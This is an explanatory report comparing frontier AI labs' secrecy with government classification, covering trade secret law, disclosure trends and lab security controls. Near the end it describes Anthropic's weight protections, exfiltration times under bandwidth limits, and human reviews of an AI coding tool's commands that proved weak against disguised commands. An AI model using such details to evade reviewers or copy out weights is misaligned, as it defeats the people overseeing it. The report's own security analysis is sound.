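# Are Frontier AI Labs Adopting Secrecy Like Government Classification?

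## What would make a company's secrecy resemble classification?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. Like other technology companies, they keep much of their work secret. The US government now also cares who obtains that work. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a June 2026 presidential memo told those agencies to keep foreign adversaries away from the most advanced models and the data centers that run them. The labs' secrecy therefore invites comparison with classification, a government system that formally marks information as secret, grades it, restricts who may read it and punishes people who leak it.

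A fair comparison of company secrecy with classification needs a definition of each system and a fixed set of points on which to compare them. A list of an AI lab's security measures is not enough. It will look a little like classification whatever the lab's motives, since soft-drink companies and weapons laboratories both use locked rooms and confidentiality agreements.

### What a frontier lab has to hide

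A lab's most obvious secret is its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model. Labs also guard algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. Other secrets include training data, internal test results (which may reveal how well a model attacks computer systems, or where its safeguards fail), and plans such as release dates and purchases of computing power.

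Model weights are a digital file, so a lab can keep them on a few secured servers and concentrate its defenses there. An insight can exist in several forms at once. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, gives the example of a training recipe that exists as code, as an internal document and as knowledge in its developers' heads. A thief needs only one of the three. Some insights are large, such as a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit into a few sentences, and size is not a reliable guide to value. Participants in the study's workshop said that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

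The RAND team also asked 20 experts in AI and security how feasible various attacks would be. The experts rated human spying, and attacks that exploit weaknesses in a lab's staff and procedures, as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability. These ratings are informed opinion rather than a count of thefts, but they are plausible because a firewall does not stop people from talking.

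A thief also gains something different from stealing weights than from stealing a research insight. Stolen weights work at once, with no further research. A stolen insight is useless without the computers, data and engineers to apply it, but a well-equipped rival can use it to improve its current model and every later one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold reduction each year. On that trend, stealing a technique that halves the computing power a lab needs gives the thief about eight months of the whole field's progress, for as long as nobody else discovers it independently.

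A company's secrecy resembles classification more when it protects insights than when it protects only model weights. A lab can guard weights as an object, but to protect insights it has to control what people know, whom they talk to and, at the extreme, where they travel. Governments built classification largely to control people in that way.

### How the US government classifies information

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for most US government secrets. It lets an official classify information only when four conditions are all met. The official must have the authority to classify. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The information must fall within one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, intelligence methods, cryptology and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating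 to the national security". And the official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

Officials set the classification level by the damage they expect a release to cause: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. If they have significant doubt about whether to classify something, they must leave it unclassified, and if they are in doubt about the level, they must choose the lower one.

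Authority to make the initial decision to classify information belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and government officials who hold it by designation or written delegation. Nobody at a private company has this authority. An employee of a government contractor who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

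To read classified information, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know. A clearance is the government's finding, after an investigation, that the person is eligible for access. Need-to-know means that a particular government task requires the particular information, so even a general with a Top Secret clearance may not browse classified information freely.

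Classification is also supposed to end, so the official who classifies information sets a date or event for its declassification at the start. If the official can't identify an earlier date, the term is 10 years, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. Records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified at 25 years unless an agency gets an exemption. A few kinds of information, including the identities of human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, can stay classified beyond 50 years.

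The order also limits classification. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, to spare an agency embarrassment or to restrain competition. The penalties apply both to people who leak and to officials who knowingly, willfully or negligently classify information in violation of the rules. Anyone with authorized access may challenge a classification and appeal to a panel drawn from six parts of the government. The Information Security Oversight Office, within the National Archives, can inspect agencies on site. In all of these checks, though, the executive branch is overseeing itself, and an agency head who loses before the panel can appeal to the president.

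Information about nuclear weapons comes under a separate, older system. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 continued the rigid controls of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, according to *Security Classification of Information*. The act also created a category called Restricted Data. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, it covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium), and the use of that material for energy. Congress defined this category by subject, whereas the executive order leaves each decision to an official. Whether the government could apply either system to a lab's own research is a separate legal question.

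### What makes a trade secret

Courts were protecting business secrets long before presidents issued classification orders. In 1837 Massachusetts's highest court held the seller of a chocolate factory to a promise to keep its recipe confidential. In 1868 the same court approved an injunction in a case about an employee who had left with secrets for manufacturing gunny cloth. IPWatchdog's *The Artificial Distinction Between Trade Secrets and ‘Confidential Information’* (2022) explains that the 1868 opinion treated a trade secret as property that rests on the trust of the people who share it and may last forever, as long as the owner enforces that trust.

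The federal definition of a trade secret comes from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which made theft of trade secrets a federal crime. Congress amended the definition in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which also let owners sue in federal court. The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) covers almost any financial, business, scientific, technical or engineering information, in any form, that meets two tests. The owner must have "taken reasonable measures to keep such information secret", and the information must have actual or potential economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Model weights, training code and unpublished test results easily fit this definition.

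Trade secret protection has gaps that classification doesn't. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful, so a rival that works out a lab's training method for itself isn't liable to the lab. *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, also says that facts an employee learns on the job may be trade secrets, but the skills and talents the employee develops there are not. That distinction can be hard to draw when an AI researcher changes employers.

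The legal test of reasonable measures explains much corporate secrecy, even where national security is not a concern. A company that leaves its code open to every employee and visitor may find, when it sues a departing engineer, that it has no trade secret to defend. To avoid this, a company's lawyers will want staff to sign confidentiality agreements, each file restricted to the teams that use it, and a record of these precautions to show a judge. A lab could do all of this without considering foreign spies, so a rule that stops its researchers from opening another team's documents may have come from the legal department.

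Some companies hold classified information as well as their own secrets, because they do classified work for the government. A facility clearance is the government's finding that a company is eligible for access to classified information. *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires that this access meet a legitimate government need. A company cannot apply for its own clearance, so a government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it.

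### Eight features for comparison

Presidential orders on classification typically specify who may classify information, which levels exist, who gets access, and how and when secrecy ends, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. A checklist for comparing a company's secrecy with classification could include those four matters, along with how people are vetted, how material is handled, how leaks are punished, and what powers outside inspectors have.

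| Feature | Government classification | Trade secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is secret | An official with legal authority to classify, or Congress by statute | The owner |
| What the secrecy covers, and its grades | National security subjects, in three legal levels | Any information valuable because secret; grades are optional |
| Who gets access | Cleared people who have signed an agreement and need to know | Whomever the owner chooses, usually under a confidentiality agreement |
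| Who vets people | The government | The employer |
| How holders handle the material | Government rules for marking, storing, sending and destroying it | Reasonable measures of the owner's choosing |
| What sanctions follow | Loss of access or job, and criminal prosecution for some leaks | Dismissal, a civil suit, and criminal prosecution for some thefts |
| How long secrecy lasts | Until a set date in most cases, with long exceptions for some subjects | Until the secret gets out or the owner gives it up |
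| Who outside can inspect | A government oversight office and an appeals panel | No standing inspector; a court can order disclosure in a lawsuit |

The row on grades is easy to misread because many companies sort their files into tiers with names such as "confidential" or "restricted", and security specialists call this data classification. The labels have no force outside the company beyond what contract and trade secret law give them, and an employee who mislabels a "restricted" slide deck has broken a company policy.

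Handling is a matter of degree. In the RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each matched to a stronger class of attacker than the last. The measures at ISL1 and ISL2 are ordinary good practice, which most frontier labs may already follow. ISL3 adds formal data classification, programs to detect disloyal insiders and the division of computer networks into separate zones. A normal company could probably manage all of these, so a lab at ISL3 still resembles a careful company. ISL4 and ISL5 include isolated facilities with shielding against stray electronic signals, vetting of staff to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these steps may be impossible without the government's help, and an intelligence officer would recognize the working conditions at ISL5.

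The table also shows that trade secrecy has fewer restrictions than classification, which critics of government secrecy may not expect. Officials are not allowed to classify information to restrain competition, whereas trade secrets exist to protect an advantage over competitors. An official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do, but a company doesn't have to unless a lawsuit forces it to. A lab that adopted the government's security measures for classified information without its rules on expiry, appeal and misuse would have strong secrecy with fewer limits than the government sets for itself, at least on paper.

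### A secret recipe and a warhead design

Two famous secrets show how the checklist works in practice. The first is Coca-Cola's formula, which bottlers asked to see when they sued the company in a Delaware federal court over the price of diet Coke syrup. *Coca-Cola Bottling Co. of Shreveport, Inc. v. Coca-Cola Co.* (Schwartz, 1985), the judge's ruling on that request, describes the company's precautions. The only written copy of the secret ingredient's formula was in an Atlanta bank vault, which nobody could open without a board resolution. Company policy let only two people know the formula at a time, and the company would not reveal their names or let them fly on the same airplane. It had also given up selling Coca-Cola in India, a potential market of 550 million people, because the Indian government demanded the formula as a condition of doing business there. Schwartz acknowledged that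 marketing hype had created some of the mystique, but found that the secret was real and carefully guarded.

The U.S. Department of Energy's order *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (August 5, 2026) sets some of the current rules for warhead designs. Every reader needs a clearance and a need-to-know, and more sensitive material requires a higher clearance. The department's lower clearance, L, gives access to Confidential Restricted Data but not Secret Restricted Data. Critical design information requires the higher Q clearance, or a Top Secret clearance with special briefings. Some information is also placed in compartments called Sigmas, each with its own access rules. Before sending any of this data, the holder must verify the recipient's clearance and need-to-know. Foreign nationals may see the data only as international agreements and specific legal determinations permit.

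Access and handling are similar for Coca-Cola's formula and a warhead design, though the formula is arguably better guarded. Two people know it, while the Energy Department's rules don't limit the number of cleared readers. Both secrets can also be kept for a long time. Restricted Data falls outside the executive order's timetable, so a warhead design has no automatic release date, and Coca-Cola had kept its formula for 99 years when Schwartz wrote. Searle's *The Criminalization of the Theft of Trade Secrets* recounts that Joya Williams and two partners tried to sell Coca-Cola secrets to Pepsi for $1.5 million in 2006. An attempted sale of that kind can bring a federal prosecution, as can a leak of weapon data.

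Trade secrecy and classification differ in who is in charge. Coca-Cola chose its secret, picked the people who would know it and set its own rules. Congress and federal officials make those decisions for warhead data, including at the private contractors that run weapons laboratories. The two differ just as sharply in outside inspection. Judge Schwartz ordered Coca-Cola to show its formulas to its bottlers under a protective order, on the ground that "nothing is sacred in civil litigation" apart from a few privileged matters. Coca-Cola refused and kept the formulas secret. In *Coca-Cola Bottling Co. of Shreveport, Inc. v. Coca-Cola Co.* (Schwartz, 1986), the judge declined to rule outright for the bottlers. He instead treated certain facts as proved against the company, such as that 99 percent of the ingredients in diet Coke and old Coke were the same, and made it pay the bottlers' expenses.

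Ordinary company secrecy and classification also differ in who may lawfully end them. Coca-Cola's directors could choose to publish the formula, but a weapons contractor that published a warhead design would commit a serious crime, however good its reasons, because the decision belongs to the government.

The eight features measure two kinds of resemblance. A company's secrecy resembles classification in practice if the company restricts files, monitors networks and limits how many people know its secrets. It resembles classification in authority if the state decides what is secret, who may know it and when it may be released. The Coca-Cola Company had a great deal of the first kind and none of the second. A lab might likewise have security that would satisfy an intelligence agency and still be completely free to post its weights online.

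### Convergence and what might cause it

Convergence here means that a lab has moved toward classification over time on one or more of the eight features, so evidence from a single date cannot show it. A lab that has kept its teams apart since its founding has not converged by doing so, any more than the cloth maker of 1868 had. A lab that published its methods five years ago and now confines them to a vetted group has moved, but possibly toward trade secrecy like Coca-Cola's rather than toward classification. Practice and authority can also change independently. A company's practices may shift for years while it keeps control of every decision, or a single government order may transfer authority overnight without changing the company's security measures.

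Three causes could make labs' secrecy resemble classification, and each would leave different evidence. The first is a shared threat. An organization that expects to be targeted by the same foreign intelligence services as the Pentagon will tend to develop similar defenses without being told to. In that case, a lab's measures should change with its estimate of the danger, and should protect information a foreign state would want even if no commercial rival could use it.

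A company's secrecy could also resemble classification because the company imitates government. Governments have decades of experience in keeping secrets from spies, and a lab that needs a security program quickly may borrow theirs, including the vocabulary. RAND's scale makes this easier because its upper levels describe vetting and facilities in government terms. The sign of imitation would be a lab adopting government practices whole, whether or not they suit a company whose researchers are used to open discussion.

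Another possible cause is government pressure, which can range from friendly advice to a binding order. Such pressure predates the AI industry. *Economic Espionage as Reality or Rhetoric* (Dreyfuss and Lobel, 2016) describes how Congress amended the Economic Espionage Act twice within a few years, to raise penalties and criminalize more conduct, while the FBI and other agencies spent heavily on warning companies about foreign theft of trade secrets. The memo that DiMolfetta reported is a more recent example, and it combines two causes. It cites foreign adversaries, which are the common threat, and calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies, which open a channel for pressure. However, the memo is directed at agencies and does not by itself bind labs. The clearest evidence of pressure would be a change at a lab soon after a government contract, request or order.

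Any of these explanations has to fit the evidence better than the simpler one that a company with a valuable lead wants to keep it. National security gives such a company a respectable reason for secrecy it would want anyway. Dreyfuss and Lobel were wary of mixing national security with commercial interests, and concluded that a legal regime designed to protect incumbents cannot also be the best one for fostering innovation. Their warning concerned the law, but it also applies to motives, because a measure that would stop a foreign spy usually stops a competitor's recruiter too. The measure alone therefore seldom shows which of them the lab had in mind.

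## How much have the labs stopped publishing?

Publishing is the part of a lab's secrecy that outsiders can check, by comparing what the lab released in different years. Frontier labs clearly publish less than they used to about how they build their leading models. They now reveal little about the models' architecture (internal design), their training data or the computing power used to train them. They still publish a great deal about what the models can do and how they behave in safety tests.

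### History, 2015 to 2024

When OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015, it said in its founding statement that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code (Fortune, 2015). On an early mission page, it promised not to "keep information private for private benefit", but said that in the long term it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when they raised safety concerns. This plan resembled classification in one respect, because it allowed secrecy to prevent possible harm but not to gain a commercial advantage.

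The first test of whether labs would keep publishing came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the organization would withhold the full model because of concerns about malicious uses, and would release a much smaller version instead. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, leaving time between them to study risks and benefits. In November, about nine months after the announcement, it published the largest version, with its code and weights, and said it hoped the staged release would be a useful test case for developers of future powerful models.

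OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a 98-page paper, the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, that left out most of what another lab would need to reproduce the model. The report gave no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons. It also said it planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

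Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the company was secretive primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment", and that safety would become an important reason later, as models grew more capable of harm. Within four years, OpenAI had gone from withholding a model because it might be misused to withholding a method mainly because of competition.

For a decade, big technology firms had recruited academics partly by promising they could keep publishing. Semafor reported in February 2024 that the top AI firms were now asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing research papers.

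### Google DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Other accounts draw on the same article, so the details come from one investigation.

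The rules impose a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often have to convince several staff members that a paper is worth publishing, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One current researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google published the transformer work in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build its GPT models.

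A fixed-term embargo looks a little like classification, in which officials set a release date at the start. Six months is short by government standards but long in AI, where algorithms double in efficiency about every eight months, according to the RAND team's trend.

Former researchers said that DeepMind had held back some work because it showed weaker performance by Google's own models, and other work because it exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A US official would not be allowed to classify a document for either reason, but Google can withhold research for both.

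DeepMind's priorities have kept shifting since. Most of the scientists who wrote the papers on AlphaFold, its Nobel-winning system for predicting the shapes of proteins, moved to other work in the year to July 2026, according to a *Financial Times* analysis summarized in PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Reassigning them doesn't stop them from publishing, but AlphaFold was the best-known work DeepMind had shared with outside researchers. A former employee had already told the newspaper in 2025 that the company now cared more about products than about research for the public good, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

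### Scoring disclosure out of 100

The most systematic evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times since 2023. A foundation model is a large model that can serve many purposes, such as the one behind a chatbot. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. One indicator is whether a company discloses how much computing power it used in a model's final training run.

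Of the 100 indicators, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 what happens once people use it. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. Each company then had a week to respond, and these exchanges raised scores by almost ten points on average.

The index's average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Six companies have appeared in all three editions. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the index's history. Writer and AI21 Labs, two smaller companies that sell mainly to businesses, followed with 72 and 66. Elon Musk's xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

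| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Average of the six | 36 | 54 | 43 |

The 17-point fall between 2024 and 2025 overstates how much less the labs disclose, because the researchers changed their method. They wrote 55 new indicators, adapted 36 old ones and kept only nine unchanged. Some of the adapted indicators are stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for saying that its model generated text, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

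The set of companies changed too. The 2025 edition scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and those four averaged under 22. For the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, the average fell by only about six points. In 2024 every company wrote its own report, often disclosing things it had never published. In 2025 only seven companies wrote their own, and the researchers had to compile the other six from public sources. Reports compiled this way scored around half as much as those the companies wrote.

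Even after these allowances, there is still a retreat, mostly among the frontier labs. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI averaged about 45 in 2023, 52 in 2024 and 38 in 2025. Meta and OpenAI account for most of that drop. They ranked highest in the group of six in 2023 and lowest in 2025.

Some companies stopped disclosing facts they had given before, so stricter marking can't explain everything. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta had said it trained an earlier model on 16,000 Nvidia chips of a particular type, but for Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use, not the number of chips. It also published no technical report for Llama 4. Across the industry, only about half of the companies now describe the stages of training and the purpose of each, fewer than in earlier editions.

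The indicators on computing power have stayed largely the same, so they allow a fairer comparison over time. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Meta satisfied 57 percent of these indicators and OpenAI 14 percent. By 2025, Meta had dropped to 22 percent and OpenAI to zero. Anthropic scored zero both times, so its ten-point overall gain since 2023 came from other subjects.

### Counting papers

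Counts of research papers show no such decline. The Prompt Index's *The ChatGPT Effect on AI Research Networks* summarizes a study of the AI section of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. The number of papers written entirely by industry authors rose from 729 in 2021 to 2,594 in 2025. The whole section grew just as quickly, so these papers made up 5.8 percent of it in both years. The share written by company and university researchers together fell from about 20 percent to 17 percent, but the study could not classify more than a third of the 2025 papers, so that drop may not be real.

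Google still publishes a lot of AI research despite DeepMind's new rules. Poleg's *Companies Publishing the Most AI Research* lists Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, as the two companies with the most indexed AI research. But a lab can publish more papers every year and still withhold the few that would help a rival build a better model, and DeepMind's reported embargo covers only papers of that kind.

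Startups publish much less. John Ioannidis, who studies scientific practice at Stanford, and colleagues examined all 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, that had existed up to 2025. According to a *Science* news story quoted in Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations*, more than half had never produced a paper or preprint with one of their own researchers as first or last author. Together, the 317 companies accounted for one in every 1,000 AI papers published in 2025.

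OpenAI's papers drew nearly 40 percent of all the citations in that data, yet only eight people at the company of about 4,500 had written five or more qualifying papers. The study excluded blog posts and technical reports, where much of the labs' output now appears. None of these counts gives yearly figures for an individual frontier lab, so they cannot show whether OpenAI or Anthropic publishes fewer papers than it used to.

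### What the labs still publish

Almost all companies publish the results of capability tests, but few disclose what went into building their models. The following figures from Wan and colleagues cover each company's leading model as of May 2025. The five frontier labs in the last column are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

| Information | Companies disclosing it, of 13 | Frontier labs among them |
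|---|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 | All five |
| Outside parties hired to test for risks | 5 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| How well the safeguards work | 3 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Detailed architecture | 5 | Meta |
| Size of the training data | 5 | Meta |
| Computing power for the final training run | 2 | None |
| Cost of building the model | 2 | None |
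| Sources of licensed data | 1 | None |
| Code to train the model | 1 | None |

Later evidence fits the same pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, found that the most capable systems were the least transparent and developers increasingly withheld training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts (a measure of a model's size).

Companies have become more open about how they protect their model weights from theft, which a classified facility would probably hide. At the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had made security commitments to the Biden administration had published nothing on the subject. Eight of the 13 now describe their protections, including Anthropic and Google, although both cite security or competition to justify withholding other information.

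Safety results usually appear in a system card or model card, a document that a lab issues with a new model. Labs do not always publish these cards on time. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. OpenAI published the card for Deep Research weeks after releasing the tool. Critics faulted Meta's report on Llama 4 for being short and thin.

Wan and colleagues found that only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their leading models for risks before release and reported the results when the models came out. Many companies publish no such results. OpenAI also runs a research blog on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. *Hello World*, the post that introduced the blog, describes it as a kind of lab notebook for work that OpenAI would not otherwise have published.

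Anthropic has become a leader in publishing data about how people use its models, according to Wan and colleagues. It has released findings from a million consumer conversations and an analysis of the economic tasks people do with its Claude models. A rival could learn something about the market from these releases, but not how to build the models.

### Chinese labs and open weights

Several leading Chinese labs publish their models' weights. According to the *Science* story, Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, then one of the strongest open-weight models, in July 2026. Leading Chinese companies have embraced open models, according to the same story, while leading American labs have increasingly kept the details of their most capable models secret. Among the startups Ioannidis and colleagues studied, those in China also consistently published more papers than those in the United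 States. Chinese labs don't always release weights, though. Alibaba kept those of its Qwen3-Max model closed in 2025.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run, study and modify it, but cannot rebuild it without the training data and code. Of the five companies in the 2025 index whose leading models were open-weight, only IBM released code that would let others train the model.

Chinese and American labs also tend to be open about different things. DeepSeek, whose R1 model was open-weight, disclosed its training hardware and how long the final training run took. It satisfied 44 percent of the indicators on computing power, while OpenAI and Anthropic satisfied none. On risks, the two American labs each satisfied 60 percent and DeepSeek 20 percent. Which labs seem more open therefore depends on whether the reader cares more about access to the technology or information about dangerous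 behavior.

### Do commercial motives explain the pattern?

Companies mostly publish good test results, which attract customers and investors, and hide training methods, which would help competitors. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from being open about training data, and that reporting a model's risks could expose a company to lawsuits from customers the model harms.

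Patents give AI companies little protection when they publish. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, told *Science* that drug companies can publish a discovery and still profit from it because they hold a patent, but AI companies have learned that they often gain little from disclosing a technical advance. Google patented parts of the transformer, but Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, doubts that anyone pays Google for it.

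The companies themselves cite commercial reasons for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said it did so "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google gave more varied reasons, including protecting trade secrets and the lack of a standard method for reporting environmental impact. It also warned that details about training data could help someone plant corrupted material in it, and that figures on computing power could help "bad actors" work out Google's approach and find vulnerabilities. These security arguments may be sincere, but they are weak evidence of a separate motive because Google also has a commercial interest in withholding the same information.

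Differences among companies are more useful for judging why labs withhold information. The three highest scorers in 2025 all sell mainly to other businesses, which want assurances about the data and risks in a product they will build on. If security were the main constraint on disclosure, customers' demands should matter less. The comparison is imperfect, however, because developers disclose least about computing power for the models that seem to use the most of it. A company would guard its strongest model most closely whether it feared foreign spies or rivals.

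Commercial motives can also favor openness. A company trying to catch up may gain users by giving its model away, as the Chinese releases suggest. This makes the commercial explanation harder to disprove, because it can account for both secrecy and disclosure. It is more persuasive for OpenAI's GPT-4 report than for the releases of companies that have given no reason, because OpenAI's chief scientist said competition was the main reason.

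A purely commercial explanation fits GPT-2 less well. OpenAI said it delayed releasing the full model because of the danger of misuse, and it did release it within the year. Commercial motives alone also don't easily explain why labs publish risk tests, since evidence that a model could be dangerous is poor advertising. Publishing that evidence may, however, help a lab recruit researchers or reassure regulators.

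OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not cite a government order as a reason for any of these omissions. On this evidence, the labs withhold a wider range of technical information than they did in 2019, but they still decide what to withhold. Cryptography may be an exception, since OpenAI and Anthropic said in December 2026 that they had restricted access to findings about weaknesses they had already reported to the US government.

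## Who inside a lab can see the weights and the research?

Frontier labs keep secrets from many of their own employees as well as from outsiders. An employee can use a model without having a copy of its weights, and can work with the weights without knowing every technique used to make them, so a lab can limit each kind of access separately. In April 2026, for example, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic got into Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, but took no weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

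Anthropic has described in some detail how it protects its model weights. Most of the specifics about OpenAI and Meta come from press reports that rely on unnamed sources.

### OpenAI's tents and Meta's closed building

The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun tightening its security in 2024 and moved faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. The newspaper relied on several people close to OpenAI, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*.

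Under a policy of "information tenting", OpenAI limits who may see a project's sensitive material and where they may talk about it. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* gives the example of o1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers. While OpenAI was developing o1, only employees it had approved for the project could discuss it in shared office space. This approval was the company's own and not a security clearance.

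Some employees found the policy almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the newspaper. As described, the policy differed from need-to-know, which is supposed to restrict access to secrets within a project as well as to the project itself. OpenAI has since refined the policy.

OpenAI also keeps its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet and requires fingerprint scans to enter some areas, according to McKay. Its other systems follow a "deny by default" rule, so they can reach an outside network only if someone has explicitly approved the connection.

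The *Financial Times* returned to the subject in November 2026, as summarized in *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026). The newspaper reported that OpenAI now walls off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and puts private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules.

OpenAI's own statements are more general. It told the newspaper that it treats the protection of its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance". In a document for governments that want to work with it, OpenAI lists hardware-backed security, cryptographic safeguards and a "zero-trust" design, which checks every request, even those from inside the company.

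Constantin writes that Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park, California, that other Meta staff cannot enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Under need-to-know rules, too, rank alone does not grant access. But the closed building mainly separates the lab from the rest of Meta, and researchers inside it may still know all of each other's work.

It is less clear how Google DeepMind and xAI divide access among their own staff. Wan and colleagues found that Google describes how it protects its weights, but a company can guard its weights closely and still let its researchers read one another's code.

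The safety frameworks in which labs explain how they would manage catastrophic risks are a weak guide to these arrangements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk treatment, which includes security controls against model theft, was 21 percent. The researchers also warned that companies may not do what they commit to on paper.

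### How Anthropic guards its weights

Anthropic applies a standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to its more capable models. It first did so in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, before it had determined whether that model needed the extra protection. The standard's security measures are meant to stop most attackers from stealing model weights, and Anthropic said they included more than 100 controls.

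Anthropic's cloud systems block anyone from saving weights to storage outside an approved perimeter. Its October 2024 plans, which are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), also called for research tools that let staff work on a model without direct access to the weights.

Selling a model makes it harder to keep all copies of its weights in one place. Anthropic offers its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and requires such partners to have security equivalent to its own. The security of its weights therefore depends partly on companies that build competing models.

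Anthropic requires what it calls two-party control for employees to access the weights. The employee logs in with a physical security key and writes a justification, and a second person must approve the request when it is made. The permission then expires automatically. A thief with one employee's password would still need the key and the second person's approval. Because few people have access at any moment, the security team also has less activity to watch.

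Two-party control is weaker if the second person approves requests out of habit. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described this problem in a different process, in which employees review commands before its AI coding tool runs them. These reviews appeared weak against even simple attempts to disguise a command. Reviewers had probably stopped being careful because almost every command was harmless. Requests for weights are presumably rarer and get more attention, but most will be legitimate too.

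Other controls make stolen passwords less useful. Only laptops approved by Anthropic can log in to systems that hold weights, and those laptops run only approved software. Users of the most powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The systems also reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations.

If an attacker gets past all of this, the last obstacle is the size of the file. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights, which are several terabytes in size. At 10 million bits (10 megabits) per second, copying out a two-terabyte file, which contains 16 trillion bits, would take 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 and a half days. That speed is hypothetical, not Anthropic's actual limit.

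| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy out 2 terabytes of weights | Time to copy out a 1-megabyte document |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | Under a tenth of a second |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | Under a second |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 8 seconds |

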